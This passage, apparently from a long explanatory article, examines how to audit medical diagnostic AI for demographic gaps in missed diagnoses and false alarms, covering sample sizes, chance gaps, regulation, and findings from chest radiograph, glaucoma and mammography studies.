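| Sick patients in the group | 95% interval around 0.70 | Patients needed at 10% prevalence | Patients needed at 0.5% prevalence |
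|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 200 | 4,000 |
| 50 | 0.56 to 0.81 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

If a test includes 50 sick patients, a measured sensitivity of 0.70 could come from a model that misses almost half of all cases or from one that misses a fifth.

The score shift lowers group B's sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.69. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size (80% power), an evaluator needs about 120 sick patients per group. That means about 1,200 patients per group at 10% prevalence and about 24,000 at 0.5%, which is closer to the prevalence in cancer screening. Comparing B with A takes only about 40 sick patients per group, because the model's opposite errors widen the gap in sensitivity.

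False alarms are much easier to measure because most patients are healthy. The shift lowers B's false positive rate from 0.159 to 0.067, and about 180 healthy patients per group are enough to detect that. At 10% prevalence, an evaluator would have them after collecting about 200 patients per group, long before having enough sick patients to detect the extra misses. A modest test set can therefore show a clear gap in false alarms but be inconclusive about missed disease. This may partly explain why Lotfinia and colleagues found many significant race differences in false positive rates within hospitals but none in sensitivity.

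In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) did similar calculations for 21 datasets used to test commercial tuberculosis software. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, a study needs at least 139 tuberculosis patients of each sex, or about 1,400 people of each sex if 10% have the disease. They estimate that 14 of the 21 datasets may be too small to compare men and women. In one dataset, only 0.2% of the 3,047 people had tuberculosis. At that prevalence, the study would have needed more than 85,000 people of each sex.

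Even large screening studies can have few positive cases in each subgroup. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covers 45,602 women, yet 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. For women screened on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI than with human readers alone, but with only 35 cases the interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference. The study found no notable differences between AI and human reading across the subgroups, but comparing the two within each subgroup would not show whether both missed more cancers in one group of women than in another.

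### Gaps that arise by chance

Many audits report the best group's result minus the worst group's. This difference is almost always above zero, even when the model works equally well for every group. If four groups each have 50 sick patients and a true sensitivity of 0.80, the highest observed sensitivity will exceed the lowest by about 12 percentage points on average, by chance alone. With ten such groups, the expected gap is about 17 points.

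Lotfinia and colleagues estimate this chance gap from the data. They draw a random sample of patients from the test set, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and recalculate the rate in each group. They then subtract each group's original rate from its new rate, which removes any real difference between groups and leaves only the random part. The highest remainder minus the lowest is one chance gap. The average over 1,000 draws is the gap to expect if all groups are equal, and the p value is roughly the share of draws with a gap at least as large as the observed one. In CheXpert, the race groups' AUCs differed by 0.034 in the median model, which is about what chance alone would produce, since the median chance gap was 0.033.

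It matters that they draw patients rather than images, because hospital collections often hold several radiographs of the same person. The MIMIC-CXR test set has 44,636 images of 11,179 patients, about four each. If a pacemaker or an old scar causes a false alarm on one image, it will probably do so on the next, so four images of one patient carry less information than single images of four patients.

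Lotfinia and colleagues tested how much this matters by randomly shuffling the recorded race among patients, so that any difference between the "race groups" was due to chance. They did this 100 times, for 13 findings and two image models. A sound test should give a p value below 0.05 in about 5% of cases.

| Measure compared | Tests with p below 0.05, counting images | Tests with p below 0.05, resampling patients |
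|---|---|---|
| AUC | 13% | 6% |
| Sensitivity | 21% | 7% |
| False positive rate | 52% | 5% |

Treating images as independent made about half of the false positive rate tests "significant" for groups that did not differ. Across the study's real groups, the gap in false positive rates expected by chance was typically 2.1 times as large when the researchers resampled patients as when they treated images as independent. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the images gave less than a quarter of the information that the same number of independent images would have given. However, this mistake did not create most of the differences in the study. Of 1,404 real group comparisons, 1,036 were significant when the researchers treated images as independent and 911 when they resampled patients.

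The sample sizes given earlier are also numbers of patients, not images. A group with 120 images of disease may include only 30 or 40 sick people.

The opposite mistake is to read "not significant" as "equal". Lotfinia and colleagues tested their method by adding random noise to the scores of the smallest shuffled group, which makes the model's ranking worse there. The AUC test gave a p value below 0.05 only 25% of the time when the noise was half as large as the normal spread of the scores, and 64% of the time when it was as large as the spread. They therefore report, beside each result, the smallest gap that would have counted as significant. For race differences in AUC at the MIMIC-CXR hospital, that figure was typically 0.082, so a real gap of 0.05 could easily have been missed. Every audit that reports no difference should include this figure.

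### Hospitals, age bands and repeated tests

An apparent difference between patient groups may be a difference between hospitals. In the chest radiograph data, all 552 Hispanic test patients came from one hospital, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from another. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined the hospitals, the AUC differed significantly by race in 40 of 117 models. When they analyzed each hospital on its own, no model showed a significant difference. They recommend reporting results separately for each hospital.

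Age can mislead in the same way. Patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the radiographs of people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, but only 28% of those on Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. Within hospitals, false positive rates differed significantly by insurance in 116 of the 117 models. When the researchers compared only patients in the same age band, the number fell to 18. Part of the drop comes from lost statistical power, because splitting the groups by age raised the gap expected by chance from 0.020 to 0.054. But the typical observed gap also shrank, from 0.089 to 0.063, which is only slightly more than expected by chance.

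Reports should give results within age bands alongside the unadjusted comparison, not in place of it. A model may miss more disease in Medicaid patients because they are younger, but the difference still affects those patients. The breakdown by age helps find the cause of the difference but does little to measure the harm.

An audit that makes ten comparisons with two error rates each also needs 20 tests. If all the groups had equal error rates and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p value below 0.05 would be 64%. Lotfinia and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. The evaluator sorts the p values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 20, the second with 2 × 0.05 ÷ 20, and so on. The last p value at or below its threshold counts as significant, as do all the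 smaller ones.

Correcting for multiple tests makes real gaps harder to detect. The strictest common method divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so running ten tests would raise the requirement from 120 sick patients per group to about 205. In a safety audit, missing a real gap may do more harm than reporting a false one, so an evaluator should publish every gap with its confidence interval, even if the gap is not significant after correction.

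### What makers have to disclose

Neither the US nor the EU has a general rule that requires makers of medical AI to publish both error rates for each patient group. The closest thing in the US is the FDA's draft guidance, which recommends that makers describe the patients in their data by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity and other characteristics, and submit an analysis of these subgroups. According to Mondaq's summary of the draft, *AI may make your device more efficient*, makers should also plan the subgroup analysis in advance. But FDA guidance is nonbinding even when final, so a maker who submitted only AUCs by group would not be breaking a rule.

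The draft has also been slow to progress. The Federal Register notice (2025) described it as neither final nor for implementation. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, which covers documents it publishes if resources permit. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the final version had moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027, so it was still a draft then. The 2027 list also includes new draft guidance on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices, asking for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

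From January 2025, a separate US rule required developers of certified electronic health record systems to show users details of the predictive models they supply, including measures of validity and fairness. Developers could choose the measures, so reporting AUCs by group could satisfy the rule. In December 2025, the US health department proposed dropping these "model card" requirements.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most diagnostic AI as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. The Act doesn't specifically require sensitivity or the false positive rate, so here too an AUC might be enough. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying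 them until August 2028 at the latest.

Reporting guidelines for researchers go somewhat further, although they have no legal force. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for studies of prediction models, calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. That covers two of the steps described here, but a study can comply by giving an AUC for each group, which doesn't show whether the model over-diagnoses or under-diagnoses that group. STANDING Together mainly covers documenting who is in a dataset, which an evaluator needs to know before choosing groups.

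The lack of a common standard makes research hard to combine. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) reviewed 87 publications on bias in diagnostic AI and scored each on ten reporting items drawn from these guidelines and others. The average was 4.6 out of 10, although some items hardly apply to the reviews and methods papers included. Five of the original studies described their measures clearly enough for a closer comparison, but they defined disparity too differently for Alluhaibi to calculate a combined estimate.

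### What makers do disclose

Public summaries of authorised devices rarely include enough data to run the test. Of the 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, only 31 (4.5%) had a summary that described the demographics of the patients studied. More than half of the summaries gave no sample size, and the median among the rest was 300 participants. If 10% of participants had the disease, a study of that size would include 30 people with the disease across all patient groups.

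Demographic reporting looks better for newer devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024, with patients' sex reported for 43.5% of them and race or ethnicity for 15.5%. The two reviews may have counted differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Demographic data also describe only who took part in the studies. Knowing that 12% of participants were Black, for example, doesn't tell a reader how many sick Black patients the device missed.

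Results by group are even scarcer, including in journals. Walston and colleagues collected 545 published validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Most (392) broke down their patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 gave both the number of patients and the product's performance for each group. Only eight did so by race or ethnicity. Walston and colleagues found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to report results by group, or that manufacturer funding made a difference. Their search ended in November 2024, so later studies may have done better. A broader review from August 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026), still lists limited subgroup analyses among the common weaknesses of studies of FDA-cleared devices.

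*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the products it covered in Japan came with results by age, sex or ethnicity, though three came with results by scanner manufacturer. One system for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE equipment and 69% on Canon equipment, and its false positives ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers. So at least one developer had already measured both kinds of error for separate groups of images. The same method would work for groups of patients, given the patients' details and enough cases.

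When a maker publishes only an overall sensitivity, a buyer can still work out how bad the result for one group could be. Walston and colleagues give a formula for this worst case, which assumes that every missed patient belongs to the group:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ (the group's share of patients)

Their example is Lunit Insight CXR, the product with the most studies in their review, which had an average sensitivity of 84%. Women made up 47% of patients on average, so sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group with a 14% share, typical of Asian patients in these datasets, the formula sets no lower limit at all, because the group is small enough for the model to have missed every sick person in it. (Strictly, the share should be the group's share of the sick patients, which makers publish even less often.)

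By the same reasoning, a group's false positive rate can be no higher than the overall rate divided by the group's share of healthy patients. A and B each contain half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones. From the pooled sensitivity of 81.2% and false positive rate of 18.8%, a buyer could conclude only that each group's sensitivity is at least 62% and its false positive rate is at most 38%. The actual worst values are a sensitivity of 69% in B and a false positive rate of 31% in A.

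## What chest radiograph audits have found

Chest radiographs are the best-studied case of opposite errors, largely because a few hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them with patients' age and sex and, in two collections, race. Audits since 2021 have repeatedly found models that miss more disease in some groups and raise more false alarms in others. Researchers have mostly argued about the cause and about whether the models actually read one group's images worse than another's.

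### The 2021 audit

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained one type of neural network on three public collections: 371,858 images from MIMIC-CXR, 223,648 from CheXpert and 112,120 from ChestX-ray14, from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also trained it on all three together. The average AUC across the labels was between 0.81 and 0.86, at or near the best published at the time. They then applied the single threshold that gave the highest F1 to all patients, and compared how often the model labelled sick patients as healthy in each group.

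In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection in the study with race and insurance data, the model under-diagnosed female patients, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid more often than others. It often missed disease at an even higher rate in patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women were under-diagnosed more often than white women, and the rates were highest for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. These differences are too large to be chance. Lotfinia and colleagues later tested the published figures and found that the highest and lowest miss rates among four groups defined by race and sex were 12.2 percentage points apart, compared with about 3.6 expected by chance.

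The misses also varied by disease. Patients whom the model wrongly cleared were more likely than sick patients overall to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). A group in which lung lesions are relatively common could therefore have more misses even if the model missed each disease at the same rate in every group.

The groups with the most missed diagnoses mostly had the fewest false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the model's errors leaned in a particular direction rather than being random. They called this a form of bias amplification, because doctors already under-diagnose some of these groups and the model might also miss patients whom doctors had diagnosed correctly.

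The NIH collection gave a different result.

| Collection | Sex with the most misses | Age group with the most misses | Age group with the fewest false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Female | Under 20 | Under 20 |
| CheXpert | Female | 20 to 40 | 20 to 40 |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | Male | Over 80 | Under 20 |
| All three together | Female | Under 20 | Under 20 |

The result for patients over 80 may be a fluke, since only 37 of their test images had the label "no finding". The NIH hospital is also unusual because it admits only people with an illness that its researchers are studying. Its collection covers fewer of the shared diseases, so "no finding" rules out less. For sex, however, only the direction changed. Men had the most misses and the fewest false alarms in the NIH images, as women did elsewhere. That suggests the direction depends on the patients and labels in a collection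 rather than on a fixed property of women's radiographs.

The choice of measure can also reverse which group appears more under-diagnosed. Among patients the model labeled "no finding", the share who were ill was lower for women than for men and lower for the young than for the old. Few young patients are sick, so a "no finding" result is more likely to be correct for them, even though sick young patients are more likely than sick older patients to receive one.

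### The dispute over patients and labels

In 2022, *Nature Medicine*, which had published the audit, printed two letters criticizing it. In one, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the experiment could not distinguish a biased model from biased data, because at least three differences between the groups might produce the gap. They did not claim that the models were fair.

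Two of these are differences in who the patients are and in how many are sick. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7% of white women over 40 and 15% of those under 40. For Black women, the shares are 9% and 21%. Having more healthy patients doesn't by itself change sensitivity, which is measured only on sick patients. But a model can pick up signs of age and give lower scores to everyone who looks young, because most young patients in its training data were healthy. The sick patients in two groups may also have different diseases. Bernhardt and colleagues expect such differences to move sensitivity and the false positive rate together, as the audit found. A developer can correct for them by resampling the data, reweighting the training or adjusting the thresholds.

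Their third difference is in the labels, and it is harder to deal with. If doctors under-diagnose a group, the records list some of its sick patients as healthy. The audit split each collection at random into training and test images, so the test labels contain the same mistakes. Suppose 100 patients in a group are sick but the records list only 80 of them as sick. A model that has learned to copy the doctors flags those 80, marks the other 20 as healthy and gets a perfect score. A better model flags all 100 and is marked down for 20 false alarms. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that a fair model would show a gap on such data, while an unfair one might show none. The only remedy may be to have experts relabel the images.

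This objection is sound, but mistakes of that kind would not explain the audit's result. They would add false alarms in the under-diagnosed group, where the audit found fewer, and if anything would hide some of the model's misses. The opposite mistake, recording disease in healthy patients of one group, could produce the audit's result, because the model would seem to miss disease those patients did not have.

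Labels can also be wrong in both directions. Software extracted them from radiologists' written reports. When researchers compared some of CheXpert's labels with radiologists' own annotations, the F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76. Bernhardt and colleagues considered this a particular problem for the small groups defined by two characteristics.

In the other letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued that researchers must account for confounding factors before attributing a difference to a patient group. A confounding factor, such as age, differs between groups and also affects the model's errors. The audit had already left Medicare patients out of its results because their age confounded the comparison so heavily.

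Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both letters in the same journal. In their original paper, they had already conceded part of the case on labels, warning that clinical records are not an unbiased ground truth and calling for careful audits of the labelling software. In the same paper, they argued more firmly that miss rates should be equal across groups even where prevalence differs, because the patients whom the model misses are at a disadvantage whatever the reason. This is a good argument about harm, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to relabel the images, retrain the model or move the threshold, which is what Bernhardt and colleagues wanted an audit to show.

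### Equal ranking with different errors

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the first part of the objection in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They used the same type of network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and set the threshold so that the model wrongly cleared 20% of all images with a finding.

For the label "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, the paper reports a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.25 for Black patients, against 0.75 and 0.19 for white patients. A false positive for this label is a missed finding. Among images with a finding, the model therefore missed 25% of those from Black patients and 19% of those from white patients. Among images without a finding, it raised false alarms on 20% of those from Black patients and 25% of those from white patients. Youden's J was 0.55 for both groups.

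| Any finding, MIMIC-CXR | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Youden's J | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Missed | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| False alarms | 25% | 26% | 20% |
| Missed, resampled test set | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| False alarms, resampled test set | 26% | 27% | 23% |

These figures show that when a target miss rate is pooled across groups, extra misses in one group must be offset by fewer in others. The test set had 30,256 images with a finding from white patients, 1,423 from Asian patients and 6,891 from Black patients. Compared with a miss rate of exactly 20% in every group, the model missed about 300 fewer images from white patients, about 40 fewer from Asian patients and about 345 more from Black patients, so the differences almost cancel. Because far more of the images came from white patients, their miss rate is only one percentage point better than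 the target, while the rate for Black patients is five points worse.

The last two rows of the table come from a resampled test set. Glocker and colleagues drew images at random, allowing repeats, until the three race groups were equal in size and similar in age and the share of images with disease. The gap between Black and white patients then shrank from six points to one for misses and from five points to three for false alarms. In CheXpert, the model missed 23% of findings in Black patients and 20% in white patients before resampling, and 20% in both groups afterward.

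For "no finding", Bernhardt and colleagues were largely right that differences between the patients could account for the gap in misses. But a hospital can't resample its patients. In the Boston hospital's actual mix of patients, the model missed a quarter of Black patients' images that showed a finding.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's images. A network trained on the Stanford images and tested on the Boston ones missed 25% of findings in Black patients and 19% in white patients, the same rates as the network trained in Boston. They take this as evidence that the gap comes from the make-up of the test patients rather than from something the model learned at one hospital. But a flaw common to both collections could produce the same result, and both rely on the same type of labelling software.

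Resampling did much less for pleural effusion, a specific disease.

| Pleural effusion | White: sensitivity | White: false positive rate | Black: sensitivity | Black: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert, original | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert, resampled | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

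In all four rows, the model misses more effusions in Black patients than in white patients and raises fewer false alarms. In MIMIC-CXR, this looks like a pure score shift, since J is about the same for both groups (0.63 and 0.64 after resampling). In CheXpert, the ranking also seems slightly worse for Black patients. After resampling, J is 0.54 for Black patients and 0.57 for white patients, and the AUCs are 0.85 and 0.87.

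The real shifts are much smaller than the full standard deviation that separates groups A and B in the example. If the scores follow normal curves, as they do in that example, the MIMIC-CXR figures for effusion correspond to a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation between Black and white patients.

### Newer and larger models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad set of images, and add a small classifier for each disease. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested three classifiers built on a proprietary foundation model whose training had included more than 800,000 chest radiographs from India and the United States. They again used resampled CheXpert images. For "no finding", J was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average across groups. For pleural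 effusion, it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. AUCs showed similar disparities, so the model seems to have ranked some groups' images less well, which a different threshold would not fix. An ordinary network trained on CheXpert alone had smaller gaps between groups and performed better overall.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, which was trained on radiographs paired with their written reports, without disease labels. To detect pneumonia, it compares how closely an image matches the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". In principle, a model trained this way might pick up less of the bias in disease labels.

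On 666 CheXpert images that radiologists had labelled, CheXzero was about as accurate as three other board-certified radiologists, or better. Its AUC was 0.917 for a widened central chest (enlarged cardiomediastinum), 0.938 for pleural effusion and 0.919 for lung opacity. But for all three findings, its miss rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. The comparisons were between women and men, old and young adults, white and Black patients, and white men and Black women.

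This is the most direct comparison with human readers, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Black patients make up about 5% of CheXpert's images, which would mean roughly 36 of the 666, and only some of those would show any given disease. The p values, some as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples that the researchers drew from the images. If so, drawing more resamples would make the p values smaller without adding any patients. The gap in misses also depends on how readily a reader flags disease, as it did for groups A and B, so radiologists who flag more images than the model would tend to have smaller gaps. If radiologists tend to miss the same disease in some group, the reference labels would miss it too, which would make the human readers look fairer than they are.

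The results on larger collections do not depend on the comparison with radiologists. In MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero missed more disease in women, in patients aged 18 to 40 and in Black patients, and these groups again had fewer false alarms. Women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by around 20 percentage points in how often the model wrongly cleared them.

Yang and colleagues also used 39,053 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, that trained physicians had labelled by hand. They looked at 48 findings that each appeared in more than 100 images and that the model detected reasonably well. Miss rates differed by more than 5 points between men and women for 31 of the findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45. Some of the individual gaps must be rough because they come from few images. The largest sex gap, 24 points, was for multiple nodules, which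 appeared in only 102 images. Still, because physicians labelled these images, errors in labelling software cannot explain the age gaps.

Learning without disease labels did not clearly reduce the gaps. Compared with a conventionally trained network of about the same accuracy, CheXzero, which was trained this way, had smaller gaps in MIMIC-CXR but generally larger ones in the four other collections.

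Chavoshi and colleagues at Emory University analysed many more images than any of these studies: 890,578 frontal and 413,444 lateral radiographs. They tested three foundation models, each with two methods of separating normal from abnormal images. The simpler method compares an image with typical normal and abnormal examples, drawn evenly from the demographic groups. The other method trains a classifier on the foundation model's output. On frontal images, the trained classifier raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.95 for one model and from about 0.87 to 0.96 or 0.97 for the other two.

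The gaps between groups persisted despite the better AUCs. They were largest for age, reaching 27.8 percentage points for misses and 29.8 for false alarms. The age gaps were wider with the trained classifier, which a developer choosing between the two methods by AUC would have picked. However, CheXagent, the model with the highest AUC, had the smallest gaps on average, at just under 7 points for each kind of error. These gaps are absolute differences, so they don't show whether the age group with the most misses also had the fewest false alarms.

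### 117 models in two hospitals

Most of these studies tested one or a few models, and when they compared AUCs by race, they used one or two labels. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 models, pairing each of nine publicly available image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) with each of 13 findings. They compared race groups within the Boston and Stanford hospitals separately, and they resampled patients rather than images to estimate how large a gap chance would produce.

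| Differences between race groups | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | Stanford (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false alarms per 100 healthy images | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| The same gap expected by chance | 3.8 | 2.9 |

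This is the strongest evidence so far that race gaps in chest radiograph models arise mainly at the shared threshold, but it does not prove that the models rank every group equally well. In Boston the median gap in AUC was 0.060, somewhat more than the 0.046 expected by chance, but the test could easily have missed a real gap of that size. At Stanford a gap typically had to reach 0.065 to count as significant. Some of these models could therefore have undetected ranking problems like those in the proprietary foundation model.

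The evidence on misses is also weaker than the evidence on false alarms. No race gap in sensitivity was significant within either hospital, so the case for opposite errors depends on how the groups rank. In Boston, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models (about 29 would be expected if the two were unrelated). Hispanic patients most often had the lowest rates. At Stanford, which had no Hispanic group, Black patients most often had the lowest rates, but the overlap was only slightly above chance, at 48 models compared with an expected 39. The models share the same patients and many share an encoder, so their results are not independent.

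The pattern is clearer when patients are compared by sex. The sex with fewer false alarms also had lower sensitivity in 102 models in Boston and 87 at Stanford, compared with about 59 expected.

The gap is clearest in Boston patients under 40. In the median model, false alarms occurred in 13 of every 100 images without the finding for Hispanic patients, compared with 28 for white patients. But the models missed more findings in Hispanic patients, 50 of every 100 compared with 30 in white patients.

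These four numbers fit a score shift remarkably well. Assume normal curves again. For Hispanic patients, a sensitivity of 50% puts the threshold exactly at the average score of the sick, and a false positive rate of 13% puts it 1.13 standard deviations above the average of the healthy. The two averages are therefore 1.13 apart. For white patients, the threshold is 0.52 below the average of the sick and 0.58 above the average of the healthy, so the averages are 1.11 apart. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79 for Hispanic patients and 0.78 for white patients. The ranking is practically the same, but white patients' scores are about half a standard deviation higher. (Since the four numbers are medians over many models, this is a plausibility check and not a measurement.)

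The earlier audits of "no finding", which tested models that separate normal from abnormal images, give firmer evidence of extra misses than audits of models that look for one disease. About 70% of the images in MIMIC-CXR have a finding, so a test of "no finding" includes far more sick patients than a test of one disease. Lotfinia and colleagues rechecked the Boston figures that Glocker's team had published for this label, roughly allowing for repeated images. The race gaps in misses and in false alarms were both larger than chance would explain, but the gap in AUC was not. However, Bernhardt and colleagues questioned the accuracy of the "no finding" label.

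Age differences do not explain most of the race gaps in false alarms. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients only within the same hospital and age band, 103 of the 117 models still had a significant gap. Lotter had earlier narrowed a race gap by giving each of the two radiograph views its own threshold, but when Lotfinia and colleagues also separated the views, 88 models still had a significant gap. Much of the "no finding" gap did disappear when Glocker and colleagues resampled their test set, but they had also equalised how common disease was in each group, which Lotfinia and colleagues did not. Even then, Glocker and colleagues' results for pleural effusion barely changed.

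Age showed a different pattern from race. Within hospitals, age groups differed significantly in false positive rate in 116 of the 117 models and in AUC in 64. The very large age gaps at Emory and in CheXzero may therefore combine a score shift with poorer ranking, and a new threshold could remove only the score shift. Sex differences in AUC were significant only in PadChest, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of those eight were models for an enlarged heart, which ranked women's images more accurately than men's.

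The choice of encoder made little difference to the race gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more encoders, some on equal numbers of images from each race group and some on reports with all mention of race, sex and age removed. They also included one untrained encoder with random settings. None of the resulting 299 models had a significant race gap in AUC within either hospital. The typical gap in false alarms was 9.6 per 100 healthy images with the race-balanced encoders, 9.2 with the nine public ones and 9.3 with the untrained one.

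## Opposite errors in other screening tests and risk scores

Opposite errors also occur outside chest radiography, and the clearest cases are between age groups. In the broadest check, Lotfinia and colleagues re-analysed nine published studies covering six kinds of medical image. At most one of 34 differences in AUC between patient groups was larger than chance would explain, compared with 36 of 49 differences in sensitivity or false positive rate. One of the studies had also tested dermatologists, and their results followed the same pattern. Only these nine of 22 studies published enough numbers for re-analysis, so they may not be typical.

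The evidence on any single test is more limited. Many studies measure only one of the two errors or include very few sick patients from some groups.

### Glaucoma

Primary open-angle glaucoma damages the optic nerve and causes no symptoms until a late stage. In *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to detect it in photographs of the back of the eye. They used 37,399 images of 1,636 people from an American trial. Expert readers had found glaucoma in 6.2% of the images.

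| Comparison | Group with more misses (share of images with glaucoma) | Group with more false alarms (share of images with glaucoma) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women (4.8%) | Men (8.1%) |
| Age | Under 60 (2.6%) | 60 and over (9.0%) |
| Race | Non-Black patients (5.5%) | About equal (Black patients: 8.7%) |

The race gap in miss rates was only 2.5 percentage points overall but 8.6 points among women. Women under 60 had the highest miss rate of any group, and Black patients aged 60 or over had the highest false positive rate.

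In all three comparisons, the model missed more disease in the group where glaucoma was rarer. This fits Bernhardt and colleagues' suggestion, made about chest radiographs, that a model may give lower scores to patients who look low-risk. But Lin and colleagues compared only the two error rates, not AUCs, so poorer ranking in some groups could also have contributed. The results may also depend on few people, because each test set had only 84 glaucoma images from people under 60 and the trial photographed each participant about 23 times on average.

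Lotfinia and colleagues' eight glaucoma models also had large age gaps when tested on 3,000 other patients, with one image each. In the median model, the age band with the most false alarms had 42 more per 100 healthy patients than the band with the fewest. Sensitivity also differed significantly by age in all eight models, but AUC did not in any. The sex gap did not reappear, and no measure differed significantly by race. However, with only 422 Black and 244 Asian patients, the test would typically not have detected a race gap in AUC of less than 0.077.

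### Screening mammograms

In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested commercial software on screening mammograms of 4,855 women who remained free of cancer for two years. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood* identifies the software as iCAD's ProFound AI 3.0. The odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women, as for white women. They were 1.9 times as high for women aged 71 to 80 as for women in their fifties.

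This study measured only false positives, because its sample included no cancers. If the software simply gives Black and older women higher scores, it should also miss fewer of their cancers, but this study couldn't test that.

In *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model for Breast Cancer*, Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025) tested a Lunit product on 163,449 screening exams, including cancers, from Emory University's hospitals, using the maker's threshold. The overall AUC was 0.91. The paper describes performance as robust across age, race and ethnicity, which is true of the AUC, but the error rates differed by age.

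| | Under 50 | 50 to 75 | Over 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 182 | 998 | 188 |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Cancers the software missed | 29% | 28% | 19% |
| False positive rate, software | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| False positive rate, radiologists | 19% | 10% | 8% |

The software missed more cancers in the youngest women and raised more than twice as many false alarms in the oldest. The gap in false alarms is far too large to be chance. The gap in misses is less certain, because a simple comparison of the youngest and oldest groups gives a p value of about 0.02 without correcting for the study's other comparisons. If the scores are normally distributed, these rates imply that the oldest women's scores were 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations higher than the youngest women's.

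The last row of the table comes from the paper's counts of women whom radiologists recalled but who did not have cancer. The radiologists' false alarms fell with age, while the software's rose. One likely reason is that younger women more often have no earlier mammogram for radiologists to compare, whereas the software doesn't use earlier images. A hospital that let this software decide on recalls would therefore shift false alarms from younger women to older ones.

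The table can't give a miss rate for radiologists, because it counts only cancers they found. The study left out 105 cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of a normal reading. The software had flagged 33 of these. Lunit helped fund the study and employed several of its authors.

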